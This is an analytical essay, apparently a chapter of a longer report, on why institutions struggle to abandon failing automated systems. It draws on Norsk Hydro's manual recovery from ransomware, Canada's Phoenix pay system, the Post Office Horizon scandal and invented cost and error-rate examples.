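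Many Norsk Hydro factories could keep running because their production equipment was not directly connected to the company's main IT platform, according to the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Ransomware taught key lessons*. But they had lost their customer lists and order books. Chief financial officer Eivind Kallevik said the critical task was to find each customer's order and the recipe for fulfilling it, as reported in BusinessLIVE's *Norsk Hydro cyberattack highlights the crucial role of technology* (2019).

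Workers at the plant in Cressona, Pennsylvania, shape hot aluminium by pushing it through metal dies. The company had more than 50,000 dies, and software normally told workers which one to use. BloombergQuint's *How to Survive a Ransomware Attack Without Paying The Ransom* describes how employees phoned customers for copies of their orders and printed them from old computers taken out of storage. Salespeople, who had no working computers, put on safety gear and ran the orders to the factory floor.

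Plants with paper records had a much easier time. At Lichtervelde in Belgium, a sales manager who distrusted the IT system printed every order each Monday and kept the pages in a binder. The attack came on a Tuesday, so his latest copy was only hours old, and the plant operated more or less normally. In Hamburg, staff had printed a list of 16,000 spare parts months earlier as part of an emergency plan, according to Hydro's *Employees find creative solutions in response to cyber-attack*. Elsewhere, people searched wastepaper baskets for customer details. One binder can't prove that records explain the difference between plants, but it held information that staff at the others said they lacked.

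Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues (2022) report in *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* that employees took reference manuals out of filing cabinets and worked by hand for weeks. They conclude that manual operation and documents stored offline were critical to limiting the damage.

### What the pensioners knew

Some instructions existed only in the memories of retired employees. Halvor Molland, a senior vice-president, said that some machines were so automated that no current employee had ever run them manually. Retired employees came back and offered to show how. Briggs (2019) reports in *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency* that other retirees knew the old paper system. At Magnor in Norway, pensioners who lived near the plant helped to print and sort orders, which required less specialised knowledge.

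Molland would not go as far as the newspapers, which wrote that pensioners had saved the company. The BBC's *How a ransomware attack cost one firm £45m* reports that in many cases production lines had to stop. Still, the retirees' help is evidence that a company can recover a skill after the last employee who had it has left, provided that person is alive, lives nearby and is willing to help. Hydro didn't want to rely on retirees again. Molland said that the company had removed "a few too many buttons" and that putting some manual controls back on machines made sense.

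### How much output survived, and at what price

The effect on production varied widely. Energy and the mining and refining of bauxite continued as normal, while primary metal and rolled products kept up normal production with more manual work. Extruded Solutions, which shapes aluminium for customers, was affected most. Three days after the attack it was running at about 50 per cent of normal capacity, according to Hydro. Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 26* reported that, a week after the attack, three of the division's four units had recovered to between 70 and 80 per cent, but the fourth, Building Systems, was almost at a standstill. Hydro's *Update on cyber attack April 5* reported an average of around 90 per cent for the three units and around 75 per cent for Building Systems.

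Restoring and replacing computers also contributed to this recovery, alongside manual work. Specialists were restoring computers throughout, and in Denmark the company's IT staff bought 25 new PCs and quickly wrote a replacement system for the shop floor. But restoration was slow in some places. Three weeks after the attack, the company had only four working PCs on its clean network in the United States. Administrative work also lagged behind production. Invoices went out late, and the company copied the previous month's payments to pay 5,000 workers in Brazil on time, which its chief information officer estimated was about 90 per cent accurate.

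Hydro put its losses for the first full week at 300 to 350 million Norwegian kroner, mostly from lost sales and margins in Extruded Solutions. Its *Fourth quarter 2019* estimates the loss for the year at 650 to 750 million kroner, and its later *Cyber attack* raises the total to about 800 million. Briggs gives the loss as nearly $71 million. On Hydro's figures, roughly 40 per cent of the loss came in the first week, so a fallback that is ready on the first day may be worth much more than one that takes a week to assemble.

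Hydro's employees worked overtime and weekends, and people changed jobs temporarily, because they knew the computers would return. An institution that withdrew a system permanently could not expect its staff to keep up that effort for years. It would need to hire more people, accept lower output or find a faster manual method.

### Check-in by hand at Brussels Airport

Manual check-in and boarding kept some flights running during a more recent outage. On the night of 19 September 2025, a ransomware attack disabled software from Collins Aerospace, an American company, at airports including Brussels, Berlin and London Heathrow. Staff at Brussels Airport had to check in and board passengers manually. Airlines cancelled 25 departures there on Saturday and 50 on Sunday. For Monday, the airport asked them to cancel nearly 140 of 276 scheduled departures because Collins had not yet delivered a secure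 version of the software.

Most flights left during the first weekend, so the staff still knew how to check people in without the software, but they could not do it fast enough to sustain a full timetable. A factory can fill some late orders the following week, whereas a passenger who misses a flight needs a seat on another one. At Heathrow, British Airways avoided much of the disruption by switching to a backup system. This was better for passengers, but it kept the work automated, so it doesn't show whether people could have taken over.

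Benefit claims can be delayed more safely than flights but less safely than aluminium orders, because delay harms applicants, as it did in the Arkansas backlog. A manual procedure is therefore a real fallback only if the institution knows how many cases its staff could handle with it and how long the rest could safely wait.

### Europe's exit plans for banks

Several rules now require institutions to plan for operating without a system, but few require them to keep people who could do its work. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, is the most demanding of the three considered here. It requires firms to have an exit strategy for any outside technology supplier that supports a critical or important function. They must prepare for the supplier's failure or a decline in its service, and be able to leave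 without disrupting their own business.

The plan must identify alternatives and explain how the firm would move the service and its data to another supplier or bring them in-house. The firm could bring a service in-house by running the same kind of software on its own computers, so the act does not require a human fallback. Because the act regulates exit from suppliers rather than from automation, a bank that wrote its own lending software would not need an exit strategy for it.

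The act requires firms to test their exit plans sufficiently and review them periodically. At least once a year, they must also test their wider continuity plans, which cover disruption to their own systems too. These tests can include switching from the main computers to backups. A bank could therefore pass every test without finding out whether its staff could assess a loan application unaided.

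### American rules on stopping AI

American federal agencies have a more direct duty to stop using some AI systems. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which gave agencies a year to adopt minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, such as testing before use, continued monitoring and human oversight. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must discontinue any high-impact system that does not comply.

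The memorandum requires tests of the AI and calls for fail-safes and human review of appeals where appropriate. It doesn't require agencies to test a replacement, or to have another supplier or staff who could do the whole job. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice that would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. An agency that has lost its fallback would have the strongest case for a waiver, so the duty to stop using the AI may be weakest for the agencies that most depend on it.

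A 2024 memorandum came closer to requiring a human fallback. It directed agencies to let people opt out of some AI decisions in favour of a human alternative where practicable. Even if few people had opted out, an agency would have needed some staff who still handled cases. The 2025 memorandum replaced it and omitted the opt-out from its list of minimum practices.

The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2023, calls for organisations to have procedures for decommissioning AI safely and to assign responsibility for switching off systems that do not perform as intended. It also calls for them to consider "viable non-AI alternative systems, approaches, or methods" when managing risks. A team of caseworkers could be such an alternative, but the framework does not require an organisation to keep such a team, find another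 supplier or test whether either could take over.

Frimpong argues that AI governance frameworks generally treat withdrawal as a technical shutdown and neglect what the system leaves behind. The paper proposes a checklist for preserving the system's past decisions, reviewing what went wrong, providing remedies and naming someone responsible after withdrawal. That would help with redress, and the preserved decisions could help staff resume the work. But because the checklist begins at withdrawal, it would not keep staff practised in that work while the system is running.

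### Rules and drills for working without software

Norway's emergency preparedness regulations require hydropower systems to be separate from a company's general IT platform, and Hydro's hydropower plants escaped the 2019 attack. Without requiring anyone to generate electricity by hand, the rule had already limited the plants' dependence on the office network, so the failure there did not interrupt the power supply.

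Jeffries and colleagues recommend training industrial staff in manual operation, with exercises that simulate losing control of the equipment or being unable to see what it is doing. A benefits office could run a similar exercise by having staff decide a day's claims with the software off, using only the records and instructions that would remain if it were withdrawn. The office could then compare those decisions with the software's to find missing records and disagreements, and use the number of claims left at the end of the day to work out how many more people it would need.

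## Sunk costs, switching costs and systems that outlasted their scandals

An institution may keep a system for years after its faults are widely known. Canada still pays its public servants through Phoenix, payroll software that began failing in 2016. British post offices still use Horizon, the accounting software whose errors led prosecutors to charge more than 900 innocent people. The owners had spent heavily on both systems and may have been unwilling to write off the money. Or they may have had no other way to do the work.

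### Which costs should count

An institution deciding rationally whether to keep a system should ignore sunk costs, which it cannot recover either way, and consider switching costs, which it pays only if it abandons the system.

Suppose an agency has spent $100 million on software that assesses benefit claims. Running the software and correcting its many errors will cost $12 million a year. Caseworkers could do the job for $6 million a year, but moving the work back to them would cost $20 million. Over five years, keeping the software would cost $60 million and switching back would cost $50 million, so the agency should switch. The $100 million is spent either way, so it shouldn't affect the decision. But if the old caseworkers have gone, and recruiting and training new ones raises the cost of moving the work to $35 million, the five-year cost of switching rises to $65 million and keeping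 the software is cheaper.

Over ten years the answer changes again, because staying costs $120 million and leaving costs $95 million. An agency that never looks more than five years ahead could keep renewing a bad system indefinitely and pay more in the end, even if it ignored its sunk costs.

Past spending can still be useful evidence. A project that has already cost twice its budget will probably overrun again, and the money may have bought something reusable, such as cleaned-up records. Both are reasons to revise a forecast of future costs and benefits, but the spending itself is not a reason to continue.

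### Escalation of commitment

People often put more into a failing project because of what they have already put in, which psychologists call escalation of commitment. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985), Arkes and Blumer asked 48 people to imagine that their company had spent 90 per cent of a $10 million budget on developing a plane that radar could not detect, when a rival began selling a better one. Of the 48, 41 said they would spend the last 10 per cent. Arkes and Blumer asked another 60 people whether to spend $1 million on the same inferior plane, without mentioning any earlier spending, and only 10 said yes.

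Responsibility for a decision seems to matter as well as money. In Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), business students divided a company's research funds between its divisions. Students who had chosen a division themselves and then learned that it had done badly gave it more in the next round than students who had inherited the choice.

The decisions in these experiments were hypothetical, and a minister or chief executive has reasons to persist other than past spending. They might lose their job by admitting failure, even if the institution would gain. But if the findings carry over to real cases, owners will hold on hardest to the systems that cost them most, and the people who chose a system will defend it more than their successors do.

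### Phoenix before its launch

In 2009 Canada began replacing the 40-year-old software that paid 290,000 federal employees. The project had a budget of C$310 million, half of it for the new software, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018). The government expected to save about C$70 million a year, enough to recover the budget in less than four and a half years.

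Most of the savings were to come from employing fewer pay advisers, the specialists who enter changes to people's pay and correct errors. The government cut about 1,200 adviser posts in 46 departments and replaced them with 550 posts at a new centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick, 460 of them for advisers. Each adviser had handled 184 employees' files on average and was expected to handle 400 with Phoenix.

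By July 2015 the government knew that the Miramichi advisers could manage only about 150 each. Many experienced advisers had not moved to New Brunswick, and their replacements were new to the job. Outstanding pay requests at the centre rose from 41,774 in January 2015 to 95,589 a year later, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Phoenix Pay Problems* (2017). Some of that increase came from departments transferring more files to the centre. Phoenix could not have caused the increase, because the old software was still calculating everyone's pay.

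In 2012 IBM, the contractor, estimated that the software would cost $274 million to build and introduce, against an approved budget of $155 million. The executives in charge removed or deferred more than 100 functions, including the ability to process retroactive pay, rather than ask for more money. In 2015 they cancelled a pilot in one department because the software had major defects and there was no time to reschedule.

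This only partly resembles escalation of commitment. People in the experiments put extra money into a failing project, whereas the Phoenix executives refused to exceed their budget and kept to their launch date. The role of responsibility in the experiments fits Phoenix better. Three people served as deputy minister during the project, so the last had inherited it and might have been more willing to stop it. But under the project's structure, the deputy minister received information about it only through the executives who had made the cuts, and they left out important problems.

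### The advice to run both systems

On 11 February 2016, less than two weeks before the launch, the consulting firm Gartner reported on whether departments were ready. It recommended starting with a few departments whose pay was relatively simple and running the old system in parallel, so that both systems calculated the same pay and staff could compare the results. If the new system made mistakes, the old one would still have up-to-date records and could pay people correctly.

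The executives did not consider Gartner's recommendations before the launch. They finished their own contingency plan in the same fortnight and never tested it. In all but one of the plan's scenarios, Phoenix would keep running while staff fixed the problem, but the executives did not specify how or who would be responsible.

Phoenix went live in 34 departments on 24 February 2016 and in the other 67 on 21 April. The executives had planned to leave seven months between the two waves, but cut this to two to save money. The government took about four months to recognise that it had a serious pay problem. Under the original timetable, it would have known this by the summer, while 67 departments were still using the old system and could have stayed on it.

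### Why Canada could not go back

By June 2017, more than 150,000 employees were waiting for the Miramichi centre to process a pay request. The government's overpayments and underpayments totalled more than $520 million. Auditors found errors in the pay issued on 19 April 2017 for about 51 per cent of employees.

The old software relied on pay advisers to do many steps by hand, so restoring it would also have required enough advisers to run it. The 46 departments that used the centre had about 184,000 employees. At 150 files per adviser, they needed about 1,230 advisers, but the centre had 460. The shortfall remained large even at the old average of 184 files, which would have required 1,000 advisers. The government had eliminated roughly 1,230 adviser posts. Sean O'Reilly, president of a union that represents federal professionals, said that when Phoenix began to fail, "the expertise needed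 to fix it was no longer there" (PIPSC, 2026). The union has an interest in saying so, but the auditors' figures support the claim for these departments.

The other 55 departments had kept about 800 advisers of their own. Pay errors increased there too, so retained staff could not make up for software that lacked basic functions. Returning to the old system would have been easiest for these departments, but they had also moved to Phoenix by the end of April.

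Outdated records were another obstacle to going back. The two systems were not run in parallel, so the old one stopped receiving records of promotions, transfers and leave once a department switched to Phoenix. Staff would have had to enter all those changes again before the old system could pay anyone correctly. Many of the changes were still in the backlog, and the work grew with each month on Phoenix.

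The government had also rebuilt its other systems around Phoenix. The new software had to apply more than 80,000 pay rules and exchange data with 34 human resources systems, which required more than 200 custom programs. The government couldn't pause payroll while it rebuilt the old system, because employees had to be paid every two weeks. Going back might have been feasible in the first few weeks, but after that Canada no longer had the staff, current records and connections to do it.

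### Phoenix ten years on

In March 2026, the Office of the Auditor General of Canada reported on the pay system again in *Modernizing the Pay System*. It found a backlog of 233,653 transactions, affecting 133,619 employees, as of 30 September 2025. About two-thirds of the transactions were more than a year old, although the government aimed to clear all of these older ones by March 2026.

The backlog had fallen from a peak of 447,080, including a drop of almost 73,000 in the previous six months. At that pace it would be cleared in the spring of 2027. But the union counted about 238,000 outstanding errors and changes in December 2025, so progress had stopped unless the union counted differently.

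All departments are due to move to a new system, Dayforce, by March 2031, as CityNews' *Phoenix backlog needs to be cleared to avoid errors in new system* (2026) reported. The government's preliminary cost estimate is more than $4.2 billion, excluding the departments' own costs of moving. The auditors judged that officials were managing the project well so far, but warned that errors still in the backlog could carry over into Dayforce.

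In January 2026 the government shortened the timetable by about three years, partly to avoid the cost and complexity of running two pay systems at once. This leaves less time to clear the backlog. The government faced a similar trade-off in 2016, when a longer overlap would have cost more but kept another way of paying people available. It has also been slow to simplify its pay rules, so it is having Dayforce customised to handle them, for at least $4 million a year.

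Sunk cost does little to explain why the government kept Phoenix. The union puts spending on the system's failures since 2017 at nearly $5 billion, about 16 times the original project budget, and the government has decided to replace it anyway. It kept Phoenix in the meantime because it had to go on paying people. According to *Don’t hide the cost of Phoenix*, a statement by another union, PSAC, the Treasury Board has recommended ending public reporting of Phoenix's costs, which may make future spending harder for outsiders to track.

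Moving to Dayforce will replace Phoenix rather than reverse the automation, because software will still calculate the pay. Yet Canada already pays people to do much of the work that Phoenix was supposed to automate, on top of paying for the software. The centre receives about 117,000 new transactions a month, and more than three-quarters need manual processing, by the first union's count.

### Horizon and the courts

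In 1999 the Post Office began replacing paper accounts with Horizon at about 14,000 branches, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office Horizon scandal explained*. Sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches, had to make up any shortfall in their accounts. Horizon sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist. Many sub-postmasters paid the supposed debts from their savings, and hundreds were convicted of offences such as theft and false accounting.

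More than 500 sub-postmasters led by Alan Bates sued, and the High Court gave two main judgments in 2019. The first concerned their contracts with the Post Office. The second found that Horizon contained "bugs, errors and defects" and that there was a "material risk" that it had caused shortfalls, according to The London Economic's *Post Office pay £47m to extend Horizon IT contract for another year*. In May 2024 Parliament passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act, which quashed convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland so people did not have to appeal individually. Scotland passed a similar law.

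By 30 September 2026, about £1,731 million in redress had gone to more than 14,000 claimants, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

Neither the judgments nor the Act required the Post Office to stop using Horizon. The judge had also found the version then in use much more robust than earlier ones, so the case for switching it off at once was weaker than the case for compensating its victims. The wrongful convictions date from 1999 to 2015, and the Post Office could prevent further wrongful prosecutions without new software, by no longer treating Horizon's figures as proof of theft.

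Post Office branches still needed a way to record sales, bill payments and bank transactions. There are over 11,500 of them, and they handle cash for customers of more than 30 banks. Clerks could add up a day's takings on paper, but they couldn't use a paper ledger to check a customer's balance before a withdrawal. After more than 20 years, many of the people running branches would never have used paper accounts. Returning to paper would have meant retraining staff and giving up services that branches now depend on.

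### The Fujitsu contract in late 2026

The Post Office was still using Horizon in the autumn of 2026, with support from Fujitsu, the Japanese company that supplies it. Their agreement runs to 31 March 2027 under the Post Office's *1 Year Extension of the Horizon Services Agreement*. The latest year costs £41 million before tax, according to the Post Office, though The London Economic gives £47 million. The BBC's *Post Office Horizon IT contract extended for another year* cites sources who said Fujitsu could stay until 2028.

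The Post Office tried to build its own replacement for Horizon, the New Branch IT project, and once expected to have it by March 2025. By late 2024 it planned to finish installing the system in 11,700 branches by the end of 2028, according to PublicTechnology's *Post Office to issue 2026 tenders for £120m Horizon deals* (2024). Costs and delays then grew, and the project was labelled "unachievable", according to Computer Weekly's *What will the Post Office scandal bring in 2026*. The Post Office abandoned it and turned to outside suppliers.

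In 2026 the Post Office signed contracts with two main suppliers. Accenture will take over running Horizon from Fujitsu and develop the central part of the new system. OneView Commerce will supply new tills for £141 million before tax (OneView Commerce, 2026). The Post Office plans to introduce the tills in phases and was still working out the timetable when it announced the contract in August (*All suppliers now in place for Horizon replacement programme*). Computer Weekly suggests that the new system might not be running until 2033.

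Even changing the company that runs Horizon is difficult. Accenture must take on Fujitsu's knowledge, ways of working and "key people", according to the Post Office's *Horizon Replacement Programme*. When the Post Office extended Fujitsu's contract to March 2024, it gave "absence of competition for technical reasons" as its legal ground. Public bodies must justify awarding contracts without competition, so the Post Office had reason to stress technical obstacles. But the failure of its own replacement for Horizon suggests that the obstacles were real.

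Short extensions can keep an old system in use for many years. Extending Fujitsu's contract by a year costs far less than buying a new system, so each renewal looks sensible by itself, as it did for the invented agency that never looked beyond five years. Fujitsu's contracts since 1999 total £2.44 billion, according to TechRadar's *Post Office confirms end of in-house NBIT system*. A government spokesperson blamed the continued use of Horizon on "past under-investment".

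The yearly cost of leaving Fujitsu does not look prohibitive. TechRadar values the two replacement contracts at £492 million, or £410 million without tax. Spread over five years for the first and 12 for the second, that is about £66 million a year, compared with £41 million for Fujitsu. The comparison is rough because the contracts cover different services, but time and technical difficulty seem to have been bigger obstacles than price.

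### Whether the Post Office escalated

The Post Office's conduct in court looks more like escalation of commitment. It spent £100 million defending itself against the sub-postmasters in 2018 and 2019, according to Computer Weekly's *Fujitsu UK pays staff bonuses*. By then it had relied on Horizon's figures for almost 20 years, and admitting they were unreliable would have cast doubt on its past prosecutions.

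But the Post Office also had a forward-looking reason to fight. If it lost, it would have to pay compensation, and the sums paid since show how large that liability was. It might have fought to avoid that bill even if it cared nothing about its past spending. The £100 million is therefore poor evidence of a sunk-cost error. It helps explain why the Post Office was slow to look for a replacement, though, because an organisation that insists its software is reliable has little reason to budget for a new system.

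### Amsterdam drops Smart Check

Amsterdam had a much easier decision. Its Smart Check model was meant to flag welfare applications for investigation if they might contain errors or fraud. Caseworkers already did this, and the city hoped a model would do it more fairly and accurately. Guo, Geiger and Braun followed the project for MIT Technology Review in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025).

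An early version wrongly flagged applicants from migrant backgrounds more often than others, and the developers adjusted the training data to correct this. In 2023 the city tried the model on real applications, where it showed new biases against Dutch nationals and women and did no better than the caseworkers. The city ended the project that November, after spending roughly €500,000 on it and €35,000 on a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte.

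The city had little to write off or rebuild. Its caseworkers had kept assessing applications throughout the pilot, so they needed no retraining and no applicant had to wait for a new process. The pilot had also let officials compare the model directly with the people it might replace, an opportunity Canada gave up when it cancelled its own pilot.

### Money spent or no alternative

Smart Check was cheap and the city had an alternative, so the case doesn't show which advantage mattered more. Phoenix and Horizon were both expensive and neither owner had another system ready, so they don't separate the two factors either. Cases in which an owner had spent heavily but could still do the work another way are more useful.

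| System | Money or effort already committed | Other way to do the work | What the owner did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | C$310 million project budget | None after April 2016 | Kept it, with a replacement due by 2031 |
| Horizon | £2.44 billion in Fujitsu contracts since 1999 | None ready | Kept it, with a phased replacement planned |
| New Branch IT | About four years of work | Horizon, still running | Abandoned it |
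| Texas call centres | $244 million paid | State staff in local offices | Ended the contract |
| Smart Check | About €500,000 | Caseworkers | Abandoned it |

Texas left an $899 million contract after paying $244 million, which is strong evidence against sunk cost as the main barrier. The Post Office also wrote off years of work on a replacement while keeping Horizon, the system that had disgraced it. If reluctance to waste money had been the deciding factor, the Post Office should have been at least as reluctant to abandon the replacement as to abandon Horizon. It could cancel the replacement because Horizon was still running, whereas Canada had moved every department onto Phoenix before it knew whether the software worked.

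Five cases chosen for their contrasts can't establish a general rule, and New Branch IT never took work from anyone, so abandoning it was not a reversal. The table also lacks a cheap system whose owner had no alternative. Tessa, the eating disorder charity's chatbot, comes close, but the charity could leave the chatbot's work undone, whereas a government has to keep paying its employees. So the lack of an alternative seems to keep an owner from abandoning a system mainly when the work has to continue, which is consistent with what Johnson and colleagues found about embedded algorithms.

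Cost may still have mattered in Canada at an earlier stage, when the government cut pay advisers to save money and so gave up its alternative to the new system. Keeping the old staff for another year while both systems ran would have cost up to about $70 million in expected savings, plus the expense of running the old software. That $70 million is less than 2 per cent of what the government now expects to pay for Dayforce.

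## Whether the conditions hold when delegation is gradual and widespread

Most past reversals drew on help from outside the failed system, such as the local offices in Texas, the veteran engineers at Ford's suppliers and the judges in Michigan. If AI takes over work slowly and in nearly every institution, there may be less of that help. Three separate changes could reduce it:

- Delegation in small steps: an institution hands over a little more of a job each year, so no single date separates the old way of working from the new one.
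- Delegation in most institutions at once: few places are left where people still do the work themselves.
- Delegation by overseers: the courts, auditors and journalists who uncover failures and bring about reversals hand over part of their own work.

These changes can happen separately, and their effects differ. England's exam algorithm affected the whole country on one day, which made its faults easy to see. Phoenix was hard to leave because it soon covered every department. Widespread delegation may therefore help people notice a failure but make it harder to take the work back.

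### How much work American firms have handed over

In early May 2026, 19.8 per cent of American firms said they had used AI in the previous two weeks, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Tran, 2026) puts the figure for August at about 22 per cent. Older figures are not comparable, because in November 2025 the bureau stopped asking about AI used "in producing goods or services" and began asking about a firm's use of AI in "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). Under the old question, use had recently fallen at the largest firms, according to Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening*. Adoption can evidently stall, although the newer figures have risen.

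Other estimates are much higher because they weight responses differently or survey different people. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) weights the Census responses by employment, so large firms count for more. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, cites a survey of individuals. The Japanese technology site @IT summarises a National Bureau of Economic Research survey of executives, and The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) covers graduates of a Goldman Sachs programme for small businesses.

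| Source | Who answered | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, May 2026 | American firms of all sizes | Firms that had used AI in the past two weeks | 19.8% |
| *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* | American firms, November 2025 to January 2026 | Firms that used AI, weighted by employment | 32% |
| Allen | American individuals, November 2025 | People who used generative AI for work | About 41% |
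| @IT | Executives at about 6,000 firms in four countries | Firms that used any AI | 69% |
| The Tribune | 2,473 programme graduates, August 2026 | Owners whose businesses used AI | 86% |

None of these figures measures how much of the work AI does, but most firms seem to have delegated little to it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that, among firms that use AI, 57 per cent use it in three or fewer business functions and 66 per cent use it only to assist people with tasks. Only 2 per cent of firms reported that AI had reduced employment. A regional survey quoted in Human Progress' *Regional businesses are adopting AI without widespread layoffs* found that more than 60 per cent of service firms used AI, but usually only a small share of their workers used it.

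For now, uneven adoption leaves many skilled people in place. Only about 14 per cent of retailers use AI, and most firms that don't use it say it does not apply to their operations, according to Garcia Luna (2026), in *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly*. But a bank that needs loan assessors can't replace them with experienced shop workers, and 50 to 60 per cent of very large firms in information, professional services and finance already use AI. To judge whether it could find staff elsewhere, an institution needs figures for its own kind of work.

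Many of the small steps also begin with employees. In a survey of small-business workers reported in MH&L News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI*, 19 per cent said adoption had come mostly from employees exploring tools on their own, and 11 per cent said it had come from the organisation's guidance. When employees start using AI on their own, managers have no launch date from which to measure its effects and may not know how much work they would have to take back.

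### An alarm that never sounds

When delegation grows in small steps, a visible trigger is less likely because the baseline for comparison shifts too. In an invented example, an office uses AI to decide benefit claims, and at first 5 per cent of its decisions are wrong. As staff pass the system more kinds of claim, the error rate rises by 0.25 percentage points a month. Managers compare each month's rate with the average of the previous twelve months and investigate if it is at least 3 points higher. At this pace the gap never exceeds about 1.6 points, so the rise never prompts an investigation.

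| Months since launch | Error rate | Average of previous 12 months | Gap that managers see | Rise since launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8% | 6.375% | 1.625 points | 3 points |
| 24 | 11% | 9.375% | 1.625 points | 6 points |
| 40 | 15% | 13.375% | 1.625 points | 10 points |

The previous twelve months are on average 6.5 months old, so when the error rate rises 0.25 points a month, the gap between the current rate and the twelve-month average settles at about 1.6 points (6.5 × 0.25). That is below the 3-point threshold, so the alarm never sounds, although the error rate has tripled. Under this rule managers would miss any steady rise slower than about 0.46 points a month (3 ÷ 6.5).

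A fixed baseline solves this problem. If managers compared every month with the launch month, the gap would reach 3 points after a year. But a fixed baseline can't separate the effect of the AI from other changes. Offices that still decide claims by hand can serve as a comparison group. If claims became more complicated and the error rate in those offices rose from 5 to 9 per cent over the same 40 months, the comparison would suggest that automation accounts for only 6 of the 10 points. It could also reveal harm that a fixed baseline hides. If claims became easier, for example, the error rate might fall in those offices but stay level in the automated one.

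Both methods need skilled people to decide a sample of claims again and find the errors. The sample also has to be large. If 10 per cent of decisions are wrong, checking 100 claims a month leaves a margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way, which is too wide to detect a 3-point rise. Checking 1,000 reduces the margin to about 2 points.

Widespread delegation would remove the comparison group, since each office that automates leaves one fewer to compare with. Having staff continue to decide claims by hand in some randomly chosen offices, or for a random sample of claims, would preserve a comparison group and keep a few people in practice. A fixed baseline would still be usable under widespread delegation, provided that someone had measured the error rate early enough.

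People harmed by a wrong decision may notice it even if managers don't. If the office in the example decided 10,000 claims a month, wrong decisions would rise from 500 to 1,500 a month, and each claimant could compare the decision with what they were owed. This is the best reply to the shifting-baseline argument, but it works only if somebody collects the complaints, as a legal centre did in Michigan.

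*When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) argues that repeated reliance on AI could leave a profession or the public less able to understand why institutions make the decisions they do. An office could lose this ability while making no wrong decisions for people to complain about. It would have to detect the loss another way, such as by testing whether its staff can decide a claim and explain their reasons with the software off.

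### Many institutions and few suppliers

Widespread delegation can also leave many institutions dependent on the same companies. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) reports that, of the owners in the Goldman Sachs survey who used AI, 86 per cent relied on stand-alone chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and 54 per cent used AI features in programs such as QuickBooks and Microsoft 365. These figures don't give each supplier's market share, but they suggest that many unrelated businesses depend on a few companies' products.

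Sienicki and Sienicki note that when essential institutions share models or infrastructure, their failures may become correlated. The 2025 attack on Collins Aerospace, for example, disrupted airports in three countries at once. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) reports that news coverage of chatbot outages has described how heavily workers rely on chatbots for everyday tasks. Its researchers asked knowledge workers to go without such tools for four days and found gaps in how they worked. A short disruption like this is evidence of dependence, but people can use it to put off tasks that they would have to relearn if the tools never came back.

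Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 cut off the whole country at once. *Beyond Code* (2025), a study of Italian programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub, found that losing ChatGPT had no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of their output, and that the less experienced programmers did better without it. A ban today would be a much harder test, because ChatGPT had been available only since November 2022 and the programmers had had little time to forget how to work without it. The researchers also followed them only briefly.

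A shared supplier can also make a failure easier to notice. The Gender Shades audit measured how the accuracy of commercial facial recognition differed by race and gender. Johnson and colleagues found that many organisations cited the audit when they later stopped selling or using the technology. One good test of a widely used product can therefore serve hundreds of institutions that could not have paid for their own. But if a shared model is getting worse everywhere, an office that compares itself only with its neighbours will see nothing unusual.

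Suppliers may have little reason to change. PredPol kept selling its policing software after some cities dropped it, and renamed itself Geolitica a month after the Los Angeles police stopped using the software. In Arkansas, the state paid the whole settlement to the people harmed, and interRAI, which had developed the algorithm, paid nothing. A reversal in one institution may therefore do nothing to help other institutions.

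### Forty employers and one pool of workers

A single employer that takes automated work back can recruit people from outside, but many employers doing so at once might not find enough of them. In an invented example, forty employers in a region each need 50 people to decide insurance claims without AI. The region has 600 trained people who have retired or moved to other jobs and would return for a good offer. One employer would need about 8 per cent of them, and twelve would need all of them. If all forty took the work back together, they would need 2,000 people and be 1,400 short.

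Training can make up the shortage if enough people remain to teach. Suppose half of the 600 assessors each train four recruits at a time, and training takes three months, as initial training did in Texas. They would produce 1,200 new assessors a quarter, enough to fully staff the forty employers in six months. If the pool has shrunk to 60, the same approach would produce only 120 a quarter, and filling the remaining 1,940 posts would take more than four years. The wait would be shorter if recruits could soon teach others.

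This pool can shrink without many layoffs. Small and medium-sized businesses were about four times as likely to skip a hire because of AI as to lay off a worker, according to PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring*. People who are never hired don't gain the experience that a laid-off worker could bring back. A low layoff rate is therefore weak evidence that an occupation is keeping its reserve of skilled people.

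What prompts the forty employers to reverse determines whether they do so together. If each has its own failure in a different year, the early ones can recruit from the existing pool of workers, and there is time to train people for the later ones. If a shared model has a serious fault, or a law bans a whole type of system, the employers affected would all need workers at once. Relying on the same few suppliers therefore makes a labour shortage more likely, even if it also makes the fault easier to find.

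AI might shorten the training if it gave recruits hints instead of answers. In the example, if AI tutoring let each trainer supervise twelve recruits instead of four, the pool of 60 could staff all forty employers in about 18 months. But a system withdrawn for deciding claims badly might teach recruits to make the same mistakes. Employers would need either a different system or cases that experienced people had checked, along with someone qualified to judge when a recruit was ready.

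### Records after many small steps

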